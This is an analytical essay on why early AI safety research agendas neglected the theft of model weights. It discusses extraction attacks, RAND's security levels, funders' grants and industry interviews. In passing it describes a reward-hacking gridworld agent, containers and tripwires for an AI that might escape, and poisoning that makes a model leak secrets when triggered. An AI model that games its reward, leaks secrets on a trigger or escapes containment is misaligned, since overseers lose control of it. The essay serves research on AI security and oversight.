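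Even these matches are only partial. The 2021 agenda proposed using machine learning to defend computers in general. It discussed tampering that makes models misbehave, whereas RAND is concerned with attackers who compromise the supply of machine-learning software to reach the weights.

Everitt and colleagues' 2018 list of problems had already included one relevant defence, protected areas of a processor. Six years later, RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing, which uses this kind of protected hardware, was an important next step in securing weights.

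RAND's study has little about the agendas' main topics. Adversarial training is one item in a long list of measures for level 2. Data poisoning is missing from the 38 routes because it is less likely to be part of a theft. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), RAND's later study of how to protect the techniques behind AI models, suggests that attackers might poison a model's training data so that the model leaks its developer's secrets when triggered. But the experts in that study were most worried about people, including employees who say too much in conversation.

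### Extraction has a score and bribery doesn't

Extraction suited machine-learning researchers because it resembled the problems they already worked on. They can propose an algorithm, count its queries and measure how often the copy agrees with the original. Tramèr and colleagues defined the attacker's goal as a close copy made with "as few queries as possible". Another team can then run a new algorithm on the same model and show that it needs fewer queries. Researchers can test defences in the same way, such as rounding the service's answers or adding a little noise to them.

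Researchers can also do this without harming anyone, either by training the model they attack, as Tramèr and colleagues did, or by asking the model's owner for permission.

Researchers can't study the bribery of employees that way, because they have no public test set and the results at one company may not apply to another. Whether an employee accepts a bribe depends on pay, loyalty, debts and the chance of getting caught, which researchers can't learn from the model's code. Companies can test their own defences, and RAND recommends that, from level 3 up, they hire outside teams to simulate insiders and, from level 4 up, they also occasionally test employees' integrity. But companies have good reason to keep the results secret, so they rarely publish papers that others can build on. RAND relied on interviews and workshops instead, and many of the experts said that most of the attacks by powerful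 states they knew about had never become public.

This helps explain why research on model stealing stayed so close to queries. It doesn't explain why the agendas didn't take up extraction, which already had an algorithm, a query budget and a score. None of the agendas includes it among the problems set out under security, robustness or cybersecurity, and they mention it only in passing, if at all.

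The lack of a citation to Tramèr and colleagues' paper in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" proves little, because "Concrete Problems" came out shortly before it, in June 2016. "Concrete Problems" did cite Papernot and colleagues' black-box attack, but that attack used a substitute model only to fool the target.

By 2021 the omission is harder to explain by timing or ignorance. Nicholas Carlini co-wrote "Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" a year after co-writing the codebreaking paper on extraction. The suggestion in "Unsolved Problems" about defending models that outsiders can only query also works less well if those outsiders can use their queries to build a close copy.

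## Who in AI safety wrote about weight theft and lab compromise at the time?

Some people wrote about theft, mostly in strategy papers and career advice. In 2019, Zabel and Muehlhauser warned in *Information security careers for GCR reduction* (GCR stands for global catastrophic risk) that states would try to steal technology from the leading AI projects, and that AI safety would probably lack the specialists to stop them. Before that, a few technical lists had used "security" in close to its ordinary sense.

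### Technical lists that took in computer security

*Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016; first published in 2015) set out priorities for the whole field, and more than 8,000 people signed an open letter supporting them. Richard Mallah wrote the Future of Life Institute's *The Landscape of AI Safety and Beneficence Research* (2017) as a starting point for discussion at a conference. *A Berkeley View of Systems Challenges for AI* (2017), by Stoica, Song and twelve colleagues, described open problems in the hardware and software that AI runs on.

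| List | Asset to protect | Attacker | Developer as a target? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russell and colleagues | AI systems in critical roles, and the software beneath them | Unauthorised parties, including states; later perhaps the AI itself | Not mentioned |
| Future of Life Institute | An AI system's software, goals and training | Hackers, other AI systems, dishonest sources of data, the system's own operators | Not in the security section |
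| Stoica and colleagues | A system's decisions, its training data and the "secret model" | Malicious code on cloud servers, people who supply hostile data | Yes, when it runs its system on someone else's computers |

Russell and colleagues divided research on robustness into four areas: verification, validity (whether the system's specification is right), control (whether people can correct the system once it is running) and security. They defined security as preventing "intentional manipulation by unauthorized parties".

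They therefore put security under robustness, but mostly described ordinary computer security. They mentioned Heartbleed, a flaw in widely used encryption software that let outsiders read parts of a server's memory, and recommended hardware and software designed to prevent such flaws. They also suggested using machine learning to detect intruders and analyse malicious programs, much as Hendrycks and colleagues did six years later. They thought cyberattacks between states and private groups might be one way AI systems could cause harm in the near future.

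The word "manipulation" doesn't quite fit a thief who only copies files, since he leaves the system unchanged. The definition covers integrity but not confidentiality. Fixing flaws like Heartbleed would also make weights harder to steal, but Russell and colleagues didn't mention that benefit.

For the distant future, they worried that a very capable AI might behave badly if nobody had solved the problems of validity and control, so they proposed research on "containers" to hold it. They expected that defending against attacks from "within" a system, as well as from outside, would raise interesting questions for computer security. Containers are meant to stop the AI from escaping, although some of the same defenses might also prevent theft.

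Security is one of the main branches of Mallah's landscape, and its section has eight parts. "Adversarial ML", which covers hostile inputs and poisoned data, is one of five items in one of those parts. Mallah borrowed heavily from the 2016 agenda by Amodei and colleagues, but he treated security much more broadly than they had. His section includes penetration testing, in which a friendly team tries to break into a system and get as deep as it can. It also covers side channels, which leak information indirectly, for example through the time a computer takes to answer.

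Mallah proposed giving extra protection to an AI's utility function, the part that specifies what it should try to achieve. An attacker who changed it could redirect the whole system with one edit. He also recommended tripwires, fake weaknesses that set off an alarm when someone exploits them. These could catch a misbehaving AI as well as a human intruder.

The last part of the security section is about misuse by the AI's own operators. Mallah suggested requiring a large number of operators, so that one person couldn't misuse the system alone, and called the topic "very underexplored". Someone who stole a model would be the only operator of the stolen copy, but the section doesn't mention that case or any other theft of a model.

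Stoica and colleagues came closest to discussing weight theft. They sorted attacks into two broad categories, those in which the attacker corrupts the system's decisions by taking control of it or altering its inputs, and those in which the attacker learns the confidential training data or the "secret model". Anthony Joseph, a co-author, had also worked on the Berkeley taxonomy of attacks on spam filters, whose first version had no category for confidentiality.

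Their concern about secrecy came from a change in where programs run. In the late 1990s, an organisation typically ran an application on its own server, behind its own firewall. By 2017 it might use many machines in a public cloud that it didn't control and might share with competitors. Those machines also ran several layers of other people's software, and a flaw in any layer could expose the application.

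Their first remedy was the secure enclave, the protected hardware that Everitt and colleagues included in their 2018 list. It keeps out even an attacker who has taken over the machine's operating system, and the customer can check remotely that it is running the expected program. Cloud companies had begun to offer a simpler option, a machine in a locked vault that staff could enter only after a fingerprint or iris scan.

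In 2017, enclaves weren't ready for large neural networks. They existed only on a few general-purpose processors and had limited memory, while deep learning relied on graphics chips, which had no enclaves. Stoica and colleagues proposed splitting an AI program so that as little as possible ran inside the enclave, and called for research on enclaves for graphics chips and Google's specialised AI chips. Until those existed, a company running a model on graphics chips would have had to use its weights outside an enclave, unless it could compute on them in encrypted form.

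The paper mentions a "secret model", but its stated research goals for enclaves are the confidentiality of data, the privacy of users and the integrity of decisions. Protecting the model isn't among them, though an enclave could do that too. The threat the paper describes comes through the cloud provider's machines, so the paper doesn't cover bribed employees or intruders in the developer's own offices.

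### Openness and espionage

People who worked on AI strategy had a more direct reason to care who held a powerful system. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Bostrom asked whether developers should release their source code and publish their methods freely. He worried mainly about a race. If several competitors are close together when very advanced AI arrives, any that stops to make its system safer may lose, so each has a reason to accept more danger to move faster.

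Theft can have the same effect as openness. A developer that is far ahead has time for safety work, but loses that time if a rival copies its system. Unlike openness, theft gives the technology only to those best able to steal it, who may also be less careful with it.

Bostrom also described how little the leading companies kept secret. Researchers at Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu regularly published their latest work, partly because talented people preferred employers who let them build a reputation. Ideas also spread when staff and interns changed jobs. As an extreme form of voluntary openness, he imagined a company putting microphones and webcams in its laboratory so that outsiders could listen to research conversations.

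A year later, *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) explicitly raised theft. The report covers how people might deliberately use AI to do harm, and it includes a research agenda whose first priority area is learning from computer security. It gives three reasons for this. Computers control more and more physical machines, so a hacked car is more dangerous than it was twenty years ago. Attackers who break into an AI system may get its algorithms or trained models. And AI may let attackers carry out sophisticated attacks on a much larger scale.

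The second reason covers weight theft, but neither example is clearly a case of it. One is the theft of face recognition datasets, and the other is the "compromise" of an algorithm that analyses satellite images. A separate discussion of robots better explains why someone might want a trained model. Some large image classifiers were expensive to train and existed only on big companies' cloud servers, which could make them "tempting for malicious actors to build from".

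Several of the report's research questions concern the control of copies:

- Could chips for AI include features that prevent copying, restrict access or help someone audit their use?
- Could researchers share risky results only with organisations that have effective information security?
- Could companies let customers use a model through a central service without giving them its technical details?

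Many AI companies now use the third arrangement to sell access to their best models. It limits misuse only while nobody else has the weights. The report did discuss whether such services would still work as computing power, data and expertise spread. That question is about competitors catching up through their own efforts, but theft of the weights would have the same result immediately.

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* says that limiting the spread of AI code would never work completely, because motivated groups with enough resources could obtain the code by espionage. It is more hopeful about reducing the risk from less capable attackers. This view may have been realistic, but the passage treats espionage as a limit on what policy can achieve and doesn't propose research on how a laboratory might resist it.

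Near the end, they warned that future systems might be so capable and easy to use that you could simply "add your own goals". An attacker without the skill to build such a system could then cause great harm by hacking one and giving it a new task. This danger makes theft much more serious, since a stolen copy would presumably make such an attack easier still.

Some robustness researchers had contact with the people writing about these risks. The acknowledgements thank Ian Goodfellow and Nicolas Papernot, whose papers on attacks were standard reading in the field, and Jan Leike, who had co-written DeepMind's gridworlds paper. Leike had also given feedback on Mallah's landscape. These contacts don't show that they had considered weight theft in particular.

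*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) also discussed protected hardware. The paper is about how developers can prove claims about their systems to outsiders, such as that a system is secure and keeps its users' data private. It recommended that companies and universities develop security features for AI chips, or at least agree on how to use existing secure hardware.

They also explained why progress might be slow. A chip designer may have to redevelop the enclave for every new generation of chips, which gets expensive when generations are short. Some AI chips are so different from ordinary processors that the existing idea of an enclave may not work on them. Enclaves on specialised chips were still largely a research problem three years after Stoica and colleagues had asked for them.

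Researchers hadn't forgotten the wider meaning of security from 2015 either. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), Critch and Krueger's survey of existential risk from AI, listed the priorities of Russell and colleagues among related agendas. Critch and Krueger thought many of their own research directions could be seen as ways to pursue those broader priorities.

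### The 2019 argument for security careers

Claire Zabel and Luke Muehlhauser worked on global catastrophic risks at Open Philanthropy, a funder of AI safety research, but wrote their forum post in their own names. They defined information security as preventing unauthorised people from accessing or altering information. Unlike the definition from Russell and colleagues, theirs clearly covers a thief who copies information without altering it.

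They predict that as AI improves, states and others will attack the leading projects with growing skill and resources to steal their technology. They argue that if highly skilled security teams don't stop these attacks, a malicious or careless group is more likely to be the first to use the most powerful systems, by stealing technology it couldn't build itself. The risk of theft is also more likely to intensify races between developers, leaving less time for alignment research and for checking how robust a system is.

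A footnote adds that the fear of theft can do damage even if no theft takes place. Suppose a company is a year ahead of its rivals and wants to spend six months testing a new model before using it. It has nothing to fear from rivals who build their own. But if its leaders believe there is a 5 per cent chance of theft each month, the chance of at least one theft during the tests is

1 − 0.95⁶ ≈ 26 per cent.

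They may well decide to test for only a month. Better security would lower the 5 per cent and so make longer tests easier to justify. Zabel and Muehlhauser gave no such figures, but they also argued that leaders will probably invest more in safety checks if confident that nobody will steal the technology in the meantime.

This makes security necessary for safety work as well as a way to protect property. A company that thinks only about profit might accept some risk of theft because it can soon release a better product. But if the stolen model is dangerous, most of the harm may fall on people outside the company, and a newer product would not reduce that harm.

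The argument depends on whether the thief would be more reckless than the developer and could use the stolen material. Zabel and Muehlhauser treated both as likely rather than certain. They gave no examples of theft from an AI laboratory, and they wrote about "AI-related intellectual property" in general, without singling out weights. They believed their view was common among people who had studied advanced AI strategy for several years, though those people disagreed about the details. Staff at OpenAI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute gave feedback on the post.

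The post also covers biology. A list of weaknesses in a country's defences against a pathogen, written in order to fix them, could also help someone plan an attack. According to the post, some states probably still had biological weapons programmes, and states were also the most likely to carry out sophisticated cyberattacks.

Open Philanthropy's experience suggested that good security experts would be hard to find. In February 2018 it began looking for one to work full-time helping organisations it funded, and more than a year later it still hadn't found one. Strong candidates could earn six or seven figures running large teams elsewhere. The job carried less prestige and didn't match any standard role, and Open Philanthropy lacked the expertise to judge applicants. It also worried that the person it hired would learn its grantees' weak points, and that grantees would feel obliged to accept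 whoever it chose.

Zabel and Muehlhauser estimated demand for about 3 to 15 such specialists in 2019, mostly in AI. They thought demand would more likely than not exceed 25 jobs within ten years, and could plausibly exceed 75 if attacks on AI projects increased sharply. These specialists would work alongside ordinary security staff. Even so, 75 is far fewer than the 1,000 specialists that RAND later assumed a leading state could assign to one top-priority operation.

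The jobs themselves were practical. A specialist would work out who might attack an organisation and what they would want, choose defences, put them in place and check that they worked. The authors also listed some uses for security expertise in research:

- applying security professionals' way of thinking to alignment
- studying how AI might automate cyberattacks and cyberdefence
- using cryptography to let rival projects or states check each other's promises, for example about how they use their computers

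None of these is research on how to prevent model theft. The post that treated theft most seriously described preventing it as a job for skilled staff, and its research problems were about other things. A machine-learning researcher who accepted the whole argument could reasonably have concluded that the field needed to hire security engineers, and carried on with the same research.

### How forum readers replied

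The replies were friendly and mostly about careers. One reader had applied for a six-month placement as a security engineer at Google because of the post and was due to start the following week. Others discussed whether government jobs offered good training and recommended books on espionage. One of them thought security issues had received too little attention, and nobody disputed that AI projects would become targets.

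The most useful challenge came from a reader who had hired security consultants and found it no harder than other hiring. The reader thought an organisation could probably get advice on encrypting its cloud servers for 200 dollars an hour or more, and so suspected that the shortage was of people who could invent new cryptography or turn theories of international relations into security rules.

The authors replied that they mainly needed someone in between. This person would think through unusual threats, perhaps including attacks by states, design partly customised defences, and then find out whether staff could live with the inconvenience. Open Philanthropy had tried a few consultants, but they hadn't met its needs. If that was typical, a laboratory couldn't rely on an ordinary supplier for protection against states, however well the supplier secured its servers.

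Asked why some people advised against a career in security, one author said the main worry had been that there might be few important jobs, probably fewer than in AI policy. But few people who cared about catastrophic risk were suited to security work, so even if many of them entered the field, they might not meet the need.

Another reader suggested finding experienced security professionals and interesting them in catastrophic risks, instead of training newcomers. That might be difficult, because many of the professionals this reader knew thought worries about such risks were mistaken. They had their own gloomy scenarios, such as mass surveillance leading to a lasting dictatorship.

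One reader objected that applicants needed a Google account to see the post's recruitment form. He pointed out that people who care about security often care about privacy too, and might give up at that point. He copied out some of the questions for anyone who felt the same way.

The post had more influence on career advice later. In 2019, 80,000 Hours was still considering whether to research information security as a career path. It announced in *Why we’re adding information security to our list of priority career paths* (2023) that it had made the field a priority, and it included the 2019 post in the further reading.

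### The security mindset

Zabel and Muehlhauser used "security" in yet another sense when they recommended that alignment researchers think like security professionals, an approach usually called the "security mindset". They referred readers to several pieces on it, including Paul Christiano's 2016 "Security and AI alignment" and two 2017 dialogues by Eliezer Yudkowsky.

A security mindset means looking for the assumptions a system depends on and asking what happens if they are false. Suppose a website asks for a customer's age. An ordinary tester types 35 and sees that the form works. Someone with a security mindset types minus one, a number with a million digits or some code, because the programmer may have assumed that nobody would.

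In alignment, the AI itself may break the assumption. The gridworld agent that puts a bucket over its head earns its reward because the designers assumed that plants which looked watered were watered. Nobody attacked the agent, but it was trained to find whatever earned the most reward, so it could exploit an error in the reward function much as an attacker exploits a bug in a program. A designer with a security mindset would look for such errors before training the agent, and would not take a few successful tests as proof that there were none.

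Everitt and colleagues used the phrase in the same sense in their 2018 review. It describes a method of reasoning and doesn't specify what to protect or from whom, so a researcher can apply it carefully to an AI's goals and still keep the weights on a badly protected server.

But the same habit could have led researchers to weight theft. Many plans for dealing with a misbehaving AI end with the developer correcting it or switching it off, which assumes that the developer has the only copy. Someone looking for weak assumptions would eventually ask how the developer knows that.

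## Did the narrow meaning cause the omission?

A graduate student who read "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" in 2016 and wondered whether anyone was working on security would have found it among the related problems near the end. The references would have led her to papers on adversarial inputs and corrupted training data. She could reasonably have concluded that security had its own experts and that they worked on these problems. She would then have had little reason to ask who could copy a model's weights. If enough students, supervisors and funders read such lists this way, the narrow meaning of "security" could have led the field to overlook weight theft.

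A real funder used the word in the same way as the invented student. Open Philanthropy gave Stanford $100,000 for "machine learning security" research by Dan Boneh and his student Florian Tramèr. It said such research "probes worst-case performance of learned models" and that it expected excellent work of this kind to be very important for AI safety. Tramèr had already shown how to copy models using their answers, but the funder's stated reason was about how models behave.

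At least four other explanations could account for the missing problem:

| Explanation | Why the lists left out weight theft | What the record should then show |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow meaning | Readers and authors thought "security" was covered | Lists that don't use the word narrowly do better, and people who do use it narrowly overlook theft |
| Scope | The lists were about accidents | Other deliberate attacks are missing too |
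| Method | The lists were for machine-learning researchers | Attacks that suit machine-learning experiments are in, whatever anyone calls them, and the rest are out |
| Low stakes | Few models seemed worth stealing | Theft appears once developers start to keep models back |
| Division of labour | Company security staff protected the computers | People who worry about theft call for hiring more than for research |

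More than one of these can be true at once.

### People who knew both meanings

If the narrow meaning caused the omission, lists that avoided that meaning should have covered theft more. DeepMind's researchers had no "security" category in 2017 or 2018, so their lists gave readers no reason to think someone else was covering security, yet they too left out theft. Russell and colleagues and the Future of Life Institute used the word broadly, and they didn't ask how to stop someone copying a model either. The exception is Stoica and colleagues, several of whom specialized in computer systems. They mentioned a "secret model". The sample is small and the groups who wrote the lists overlap, but the omission clearly also occurred without the narrow meaning.

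Some of the people involved also knew about model theft. Dario Amodei and Jacob Steinhardt, who wrote the 2016 agenda with four others, later co-wrote *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, the 2018 report that warned of attackers obtaining trained models. The report doesn't show what they had in mind in 2016, but Steinhardt must have known about the problem by the time he co-wrote the 2021 agenda, which had one sentence on secure computers.

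Daniel Dewey is an even clearer case. He had co-written the 2015 research priorities, which treated security mostly as ordinary computer security. Open Philanthropy later named him as the investigator for its grant to Boneh and Tramèr, and as a co-investigator for several larger grants on adversarial robustness. Zabel and Muehlhauser published their warning about theft while working for the same funder. These people all knew that computers can be broken into, and didn't need a better definition of "security" to learn it.

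The hypothesis is more plausible for readers, who may have known only the lists. Some researchers thought at the time that the discussion had become too narrow. In *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020), specialists in AI safety, machine-learning theory and systems security urged the adversarial machine-learning community to look beyond "algorithmic defenses", and said that a growing number of others were making the same call.

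Their examples were rejecting invalid inputs and installing security updates, two basic precautions that are hard to apply to a trained model. A programmer can often fix an ordinary bug by changing a few lines of code, but no single line causes a classifier to mistake one picture for another. Both examples concern keeping a product safe while people use it, so researchers could object to the narrow meaning of security without having stolen weights in mind.

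### Agendas about accidents

The simplest explanation for the omission in the 2016 agenda is that the agenda was limited to accidents. Accidents are a coherent subject because the designer wants the system to work and has to find out why it doesn't. Theft falls outside that subject because it involves someone deliberately acting against the designer.

In their conclusion, Amodei and colleagues wrote that small accidents were already "a very concrete threat", both harmful in themselves and likely to cause a justified loss of trust in AI. The risk of larger accidents was harder to judge, but they saw the trend towards fully autonomous systems as a reason to develop a unified way to prevent "unintended harm". They didn't explain at length why deliberate harm belonged in other work, but that follows from their choice to write about accidents.

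If scope explains why theft was omitted, other attacks should be missing too, and in 2016 they were. Amodei and colleagues put both security and abuse outside their five problems, which excluded hostile inputs as well as theft.

*Surveying Safety-relevant AI Characteristics* (Hernández-Orallo, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2019), a later survey, excluded misuse more openly. It began by describing AI safety as concerned with all possible dangers from AI, but its review of known safety problems covered only failures of a system's design, specification or behaviour. It left out "malicious or careless use" of a system that works correctly, and also the training of human operators, which it treated as outside the system. Two of its four authors, Shahar Avin and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, had just co-written a long report on deliberate misuse, *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, and the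 survey, which had a different subject, cited that report at exactly this point.

Scope explains the omission much less well after 2016. Leike and colleagues included an adversary in one of their eight problems in 2017, and Everitt and colleagues made security one of their seven groups of problems in 2018. Once a list includes one kind of adversary, a focus on accidents alone can't explain why it leaves out another.

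One could reply that the attackers in these lists were a way to study accidents, and at DeepMind they often were. In *Pushmeet Kohli on DeepMind's plan to make AI systems robust & reliable* (Wiblin and Harris, 2019), Kohli described his team's job as stress-testing systems and checking that they do what people expect. The interviewer called the team "the secure and robust AI team", and Kohli called it "the safe and robust AI team" in his reply. Neither seems to have noticed a difference, and there may not have been much of one for a team whose adversary is a program that searches for rare failures.

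The reply doesn't work for the 2021 agenda. Hendrycks and colleagues opened their discussion of adversarial robustness by turning "from unpredictable accidents to carefully crafted and deceptive threats". They plainly had human attackers in mind, so something else must explain why they said so little about theft.

### Work for machine-learning researchers

Hendrycks and colleagues defined their subject as "ML research aimed at making the adoption of ML more beneficial", with an emphasis on long-term risks and rare events. Under this definition, background checks on engineers and a rule that two people must approve every copy of the weights aren't safety research, even if they prevent a catastrophe. They accepted that technical solutions have limits and that policy would be essential, but chose machine learning because most of their readers could do it.

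A good argument for this choice is that many security engineers know how to restrict access to a file, but far fewer people know how to train a network that resists hostile inputs. If an agenda led a hundred machine-learning students to configure servers instead, research on networks would lose a hundred people, and the servers would probably be no better protected than if professionals had configured them.

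The appendix to the 2021 agenda helps to separate this explanation from the narrow-meaning one. Hendrycks and colleagues gave each of their twelve problems one to three dots for importance, neglectedness and tractability, meaning how much progress they expected from more research. Three of the twelve involve attackers directly:

| Problem | Importance | Neglectedness | Tractability |
|---|---|---|---|
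| Adversarial robustness | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Hidden functions, including backdoors | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Machine learning for cybersecurity | 2 | 3 | 3 |

Adversarial robustness was the only one of the twelve topics in the table with a single dot for neglectedness, meaning it was among the ten most researched topics at leading conferences. Machine learning for cybersecurity was the only topic with three dots for both neglectedness and tractability. So a student who believed that work on hostile inputs was enough for security would have learned from the table that many researchers already studied hostile inputs, while computer security was neglected and tractable.

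Hendrycks and colleagues measured neglect by counting papers at machine-learning conferences, so their score wouldn't change if a laboratory kept its model weights on a poorly protected server and employed nobody to monitor it.

Amodei and colleagues showed the same preference in 2016 when they described possible approaches to their five problems as "highly amenable to concrete experimental work". In 2017, Leike and colleagues left out some well-known safety problems because those problems were hard to turn into small grid worlds. The method explanation therefore fits agendas that differed on whether attackers belonged in them.

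The explanation has two gaps. First, the agendas left out model extraction, although it suited these researchers well. Second, some research on weight theft would have met the 2021 definition. Hendrycks and colleagues suggested training models to notice when a program sends data it shouldn't over the network. A researcher could have recorded a laboratory's normal traffic, copied a dummy weight file out over the same network and counted how often the detector raised an alarm. That would have been a machine-learning experiment with a score, and it is very close to their suggestion.

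### A model that OpenAI held back

Perhaps theft didn't seem urgent because there was little worth stealing. Researchers often published their trained models, and few people would have gone to much trouble to steal a digit classifier.

GPT-2 is a test case for this explanation. OpenAI announced the language model in February 2019. It had 1.5 billion weights and could plausibly continue almost any text. OpenAI held back the full model because it feared people would use it for spam, impersonation and misleading news. It released a version with 124 million weights straight away, one with 355 million in May, one with 774 million in August and the full model in November.

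The full GPT-2 model takes up about 6 gigabytes at four bytes per weight, small enough to fit on an ordinary memory stick. If someone had copied that file in March and posted it online, the staged release would have ended eight months early. So OpenAI's plan depended on keeping the weights secret, whether or not anyone described that as a safety problem. Dario Amodei, who had put security outside the scope of the 2016 agenda, was a co-author of the GPT-2 paper.

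A thief would have gained little from stealing GPT-2, so a security manager could reasonably have ranked protecting it well below protecting the company's payroll. In August 2019, two recent master's graduates of Brown University published their own version of the full model, trained with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. Training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million, more than 1,500 times as much. OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse when it released the full GPT-2 model in November 2019.

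The episode shows that by 2019 one leading laboratory thought a model's weights might be dangerous in the wrong hands, and that the danger was still uncertain and short-lived. It doesn't show what OpenAI did to protect the weights. In 2020 OpenAI offered GPT-3, a much larger successor, through a paid service without publishing its weights. If low stakes explained the omission, theft should have started to appear in the lists around then. It appeared in 2021, in the sentence about systems "unsuitable for proliferation". The timing fits that explanation, though a single sentence is a very weak response.

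Low stakes can't be a full explanation, because both papers were meant to prepare for future systems. Amodei and colleagues wanted a "forward-looking approach to safety" that would stay relevant as AI grew more powerful. Hendrycks and colleagues argued that it was a mistake to wait, because the internet's designers had built it "with neither safety nor security in mind" and decades of patches had not fixed it. They also expected future models to make it easy to produce instructions for building bombs. These concerns were a reason to consider model theft before models became valuable.

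### Interviews at 28 organisations

A company's security staff already manage passwords, update servers and watch for intruders. A model's weights are files on those servers, so protecting them may have looked like part of the staff's existing job. An agenda for outside researchers doesn't need to cover a company's routine security.

*Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives* (Kumar, Nyström and colleagues, 2020) provides some evidence on how organisations divided the work. The researchers, all at Microsoft, interviewed 28 organisations, of which 18 had more than 1,000 employees and 22 were in fields such as cybersecurity, healthcare, finance and government. At each one they spoke to the developer in charge of building models and the person responsible for securing the organisation's computers. Sometimes the two roles were in different teams, and sometimes one person held both.

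The interviewers read out a list of attacks on machine-learning systems and asked which one would hurt the organisation most:

| Attack | Organisations that chose it |
|---|---|
| Poisoned training data | 10 |
| Model stealing | 6 |
| Recovering private training data from a model | 4 |
| Backdoored model | 4 |
| Finding out whether someone's data were used in training | 3 |
| Adversarial examples | 2 |
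| Five others, including supply-chain attacks and flaws in software components | 0 |

The choices add up to 29, although each of the 28 organisations could pick only one, but this small discrepancy doesn't affect the ranking. Adversarial examples, the most studied attack in the research literature, came last among the attacks that anyone chose. Kumar and colleagues thought that poisoning worried people partly because of Tay, a notorious Microsoft chatbot. A company that used models to suggest financial products feared an "inappropriate recommendation like attack on Tay".

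"Model stealing" came second, but it seems to have meant copying a model from the outside. A large retailer worried that somebody might "reverse engineer" its algorithm. The list had no entry for an intruder who copies the model's files, so we can't tell from the interviews how many organisations feared that.

They do show what security staff thought their job was. "Our top threat vector is spearphishing and malware on the box," said one analyst, who thought adversarial machine learning "looks futuristic". A spearphishing email is written to trick a particular employee, often into giving up a password, and is one way an intruder might reach a model's weights. This analyst took "security" to mean ordinary computer security and found the attacks in the machine-learning papers unfamiliar.

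The organisations were badly prepared for those unfamiliar attacks. Only five had working knowledge of adversarial machine learning, and only six were ready to assign staff to it. Of the 25 that gave a usable answer, 22 lacked the right tools to secure their models, though Kumar and colleagues' introduction gives this as 25 of 28. According to *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (2026), a later study by Boenisch and colleagues with 72 participants similarly found that practitioners knew little about threats to security and privacy, because their employers put functionality first.

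Kumar and colleagues, who worked at a large software company, then listed twelve gaps for researchers to fill, including logging, attack simulations by an independent team, forensics after a break-in and playbooks for responding to an attack. None of the twelve is specifically about stopping an intruder from copying a model. Scope and method can't explain the omission, because they wrote only about deliberate attacks, excluding reward hacking and distributional shift (two of the accident problems from 2016), and were willing to recommend work that wasn't machine learning. The most likely reason is that they took ordinary security for granted and wanted to add what was missing from it, though starting from a list of machine-learning attacks may also have contributed.

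Other parts of the interviews suggest that the division of labour may leave some work undone, because each group can assume that another has done it. Many security analysts assumed that well-known machine-learning software was already safe from attack because large companies had published it. One organisation that rented its models from a supplier expected the supplier to make them robust.

None of the 28 organisations was an AI laboratory or a start-up. A leading laboratory's security team had to protect something much more valuable than a retailer's model, possibly against a state. Hendrycks and colleagues warned that competition pushes companies to take shortcuts on safety, and the same pressure applies to spending on guarding weights. *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security*, published by Open Philanthropy under its new name, Coefficient Giving, later argued similarly that firms have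 weak commercial incentives to invest in safety or security. If that was also true before 2022, leaving the protection of weights to company staff was a reasonable division of labour but carried a real risk.

### Where Open Philanthropy's money went

Open Philanthropy was a major funder of AI safety research, so its grants give some idea of which problems attracted funding. Most of the larger grants went to academics working "on adversarial robustness as a means to improve AI safety", in the words of Open Philanthropy's *UC Santa Cruz — Adversarial Robustness Research*. Good Ventures, a foundation that works with Open Philanthropy, lists an award date of August 2021 in *University of Southern California — Adversarial Robustness Research*.

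| Recipient | Purpose | Amount | Date | Listed by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford | Workshop on machine learning and computer security | $6,771 | By June 2020 | Open Philanthropy |
| UC Santa Cruz (Cihang Xie) | Adversarial robustness | $265,000 | January 2021 | Open Philanthropy |
| UC Berkeley (Aditi Raghunathan) | Adversarial robustness | $87,829 | August 2021 | Open Philanthropy |
| Southern California (Robin Jia) | Adversarial robustness | $320,000 | August 2021 | Good Ventures |
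| MIT (Aleksander Madry) | Adversarial robustness | $1,430,000 | Unconfirmed | Open Philanthropy |
| Tübingen (Wieland Brendel) | Robustness | $590,000 | Unconfirmed | Open Philanthropy |
| Stanford (Dimitris Tsipras) | Adversarial robustness | $330,792 | Unconfirmed | Open Philanthropy |
| UC Berkeley (David Wagner) | Adversarial robustness | $330,000 | Unconfirmed | Open Philanthropy |
| Carnegie Mellon (Zico Kolter) | Adversarial robustness | $330,000 | Unconfirmed | Open Philanthropy |
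| Tübingen (Matthias Hein) | Adversarial robustness | $300,000 | Unconfirmed | Open Philanthropy |
| Berryville Institute (Gary McGraw) | Machine-learning security | $150,000 | Unconfirmed | Open Philanthropy |
| Stanford (Dan Boneh, Florian Tramèr) | Machine-learning security | $100,000 | Unconfirmed | Open Philanthropy |
| **Information security** | | | | |
| Georgetown | Fellowship on AI and cybersecurity policy | $246,564 | December 2021 | Open Philanthropy |
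| Wavefront Security | Cheaper security services for non-profits | $206,464 | Unconfirmed | Open Philanthropy |
| Effective Altruism Israel | Training information-security talent | $139,228 | Unconfirmed | Open Philanthropy |

The grants with firm dates up to the end of 2021 total about $680,000 for robustness and machine-learning security and $247,000 for information security, a ratio of nearly three to one. Including all the undated grants raises the totals to $4.24 million and $592,000, or about seven to one, but some of those grants may have come after 2021. The table may also be missing grants. It leaves out a Stanford grant for Shibani Santurkar's robustness research, which Longterm Wiki's *Grant* dates to August 2021, because it has the same amount as the Tsipras grant and may be a duplicate record. Counting it would raise the dated total for robustness to about $1.01 million.

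The one information-security grant with a firm date paid for a policy fellowship, not for protecting a developer's weights. Good Ventures' *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — AI Standards* records $300,000 in July 2021 for work on AI safety standards, with a related grant to the Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity. Despite the centre's name, this money wasn't for securing laboratories either.

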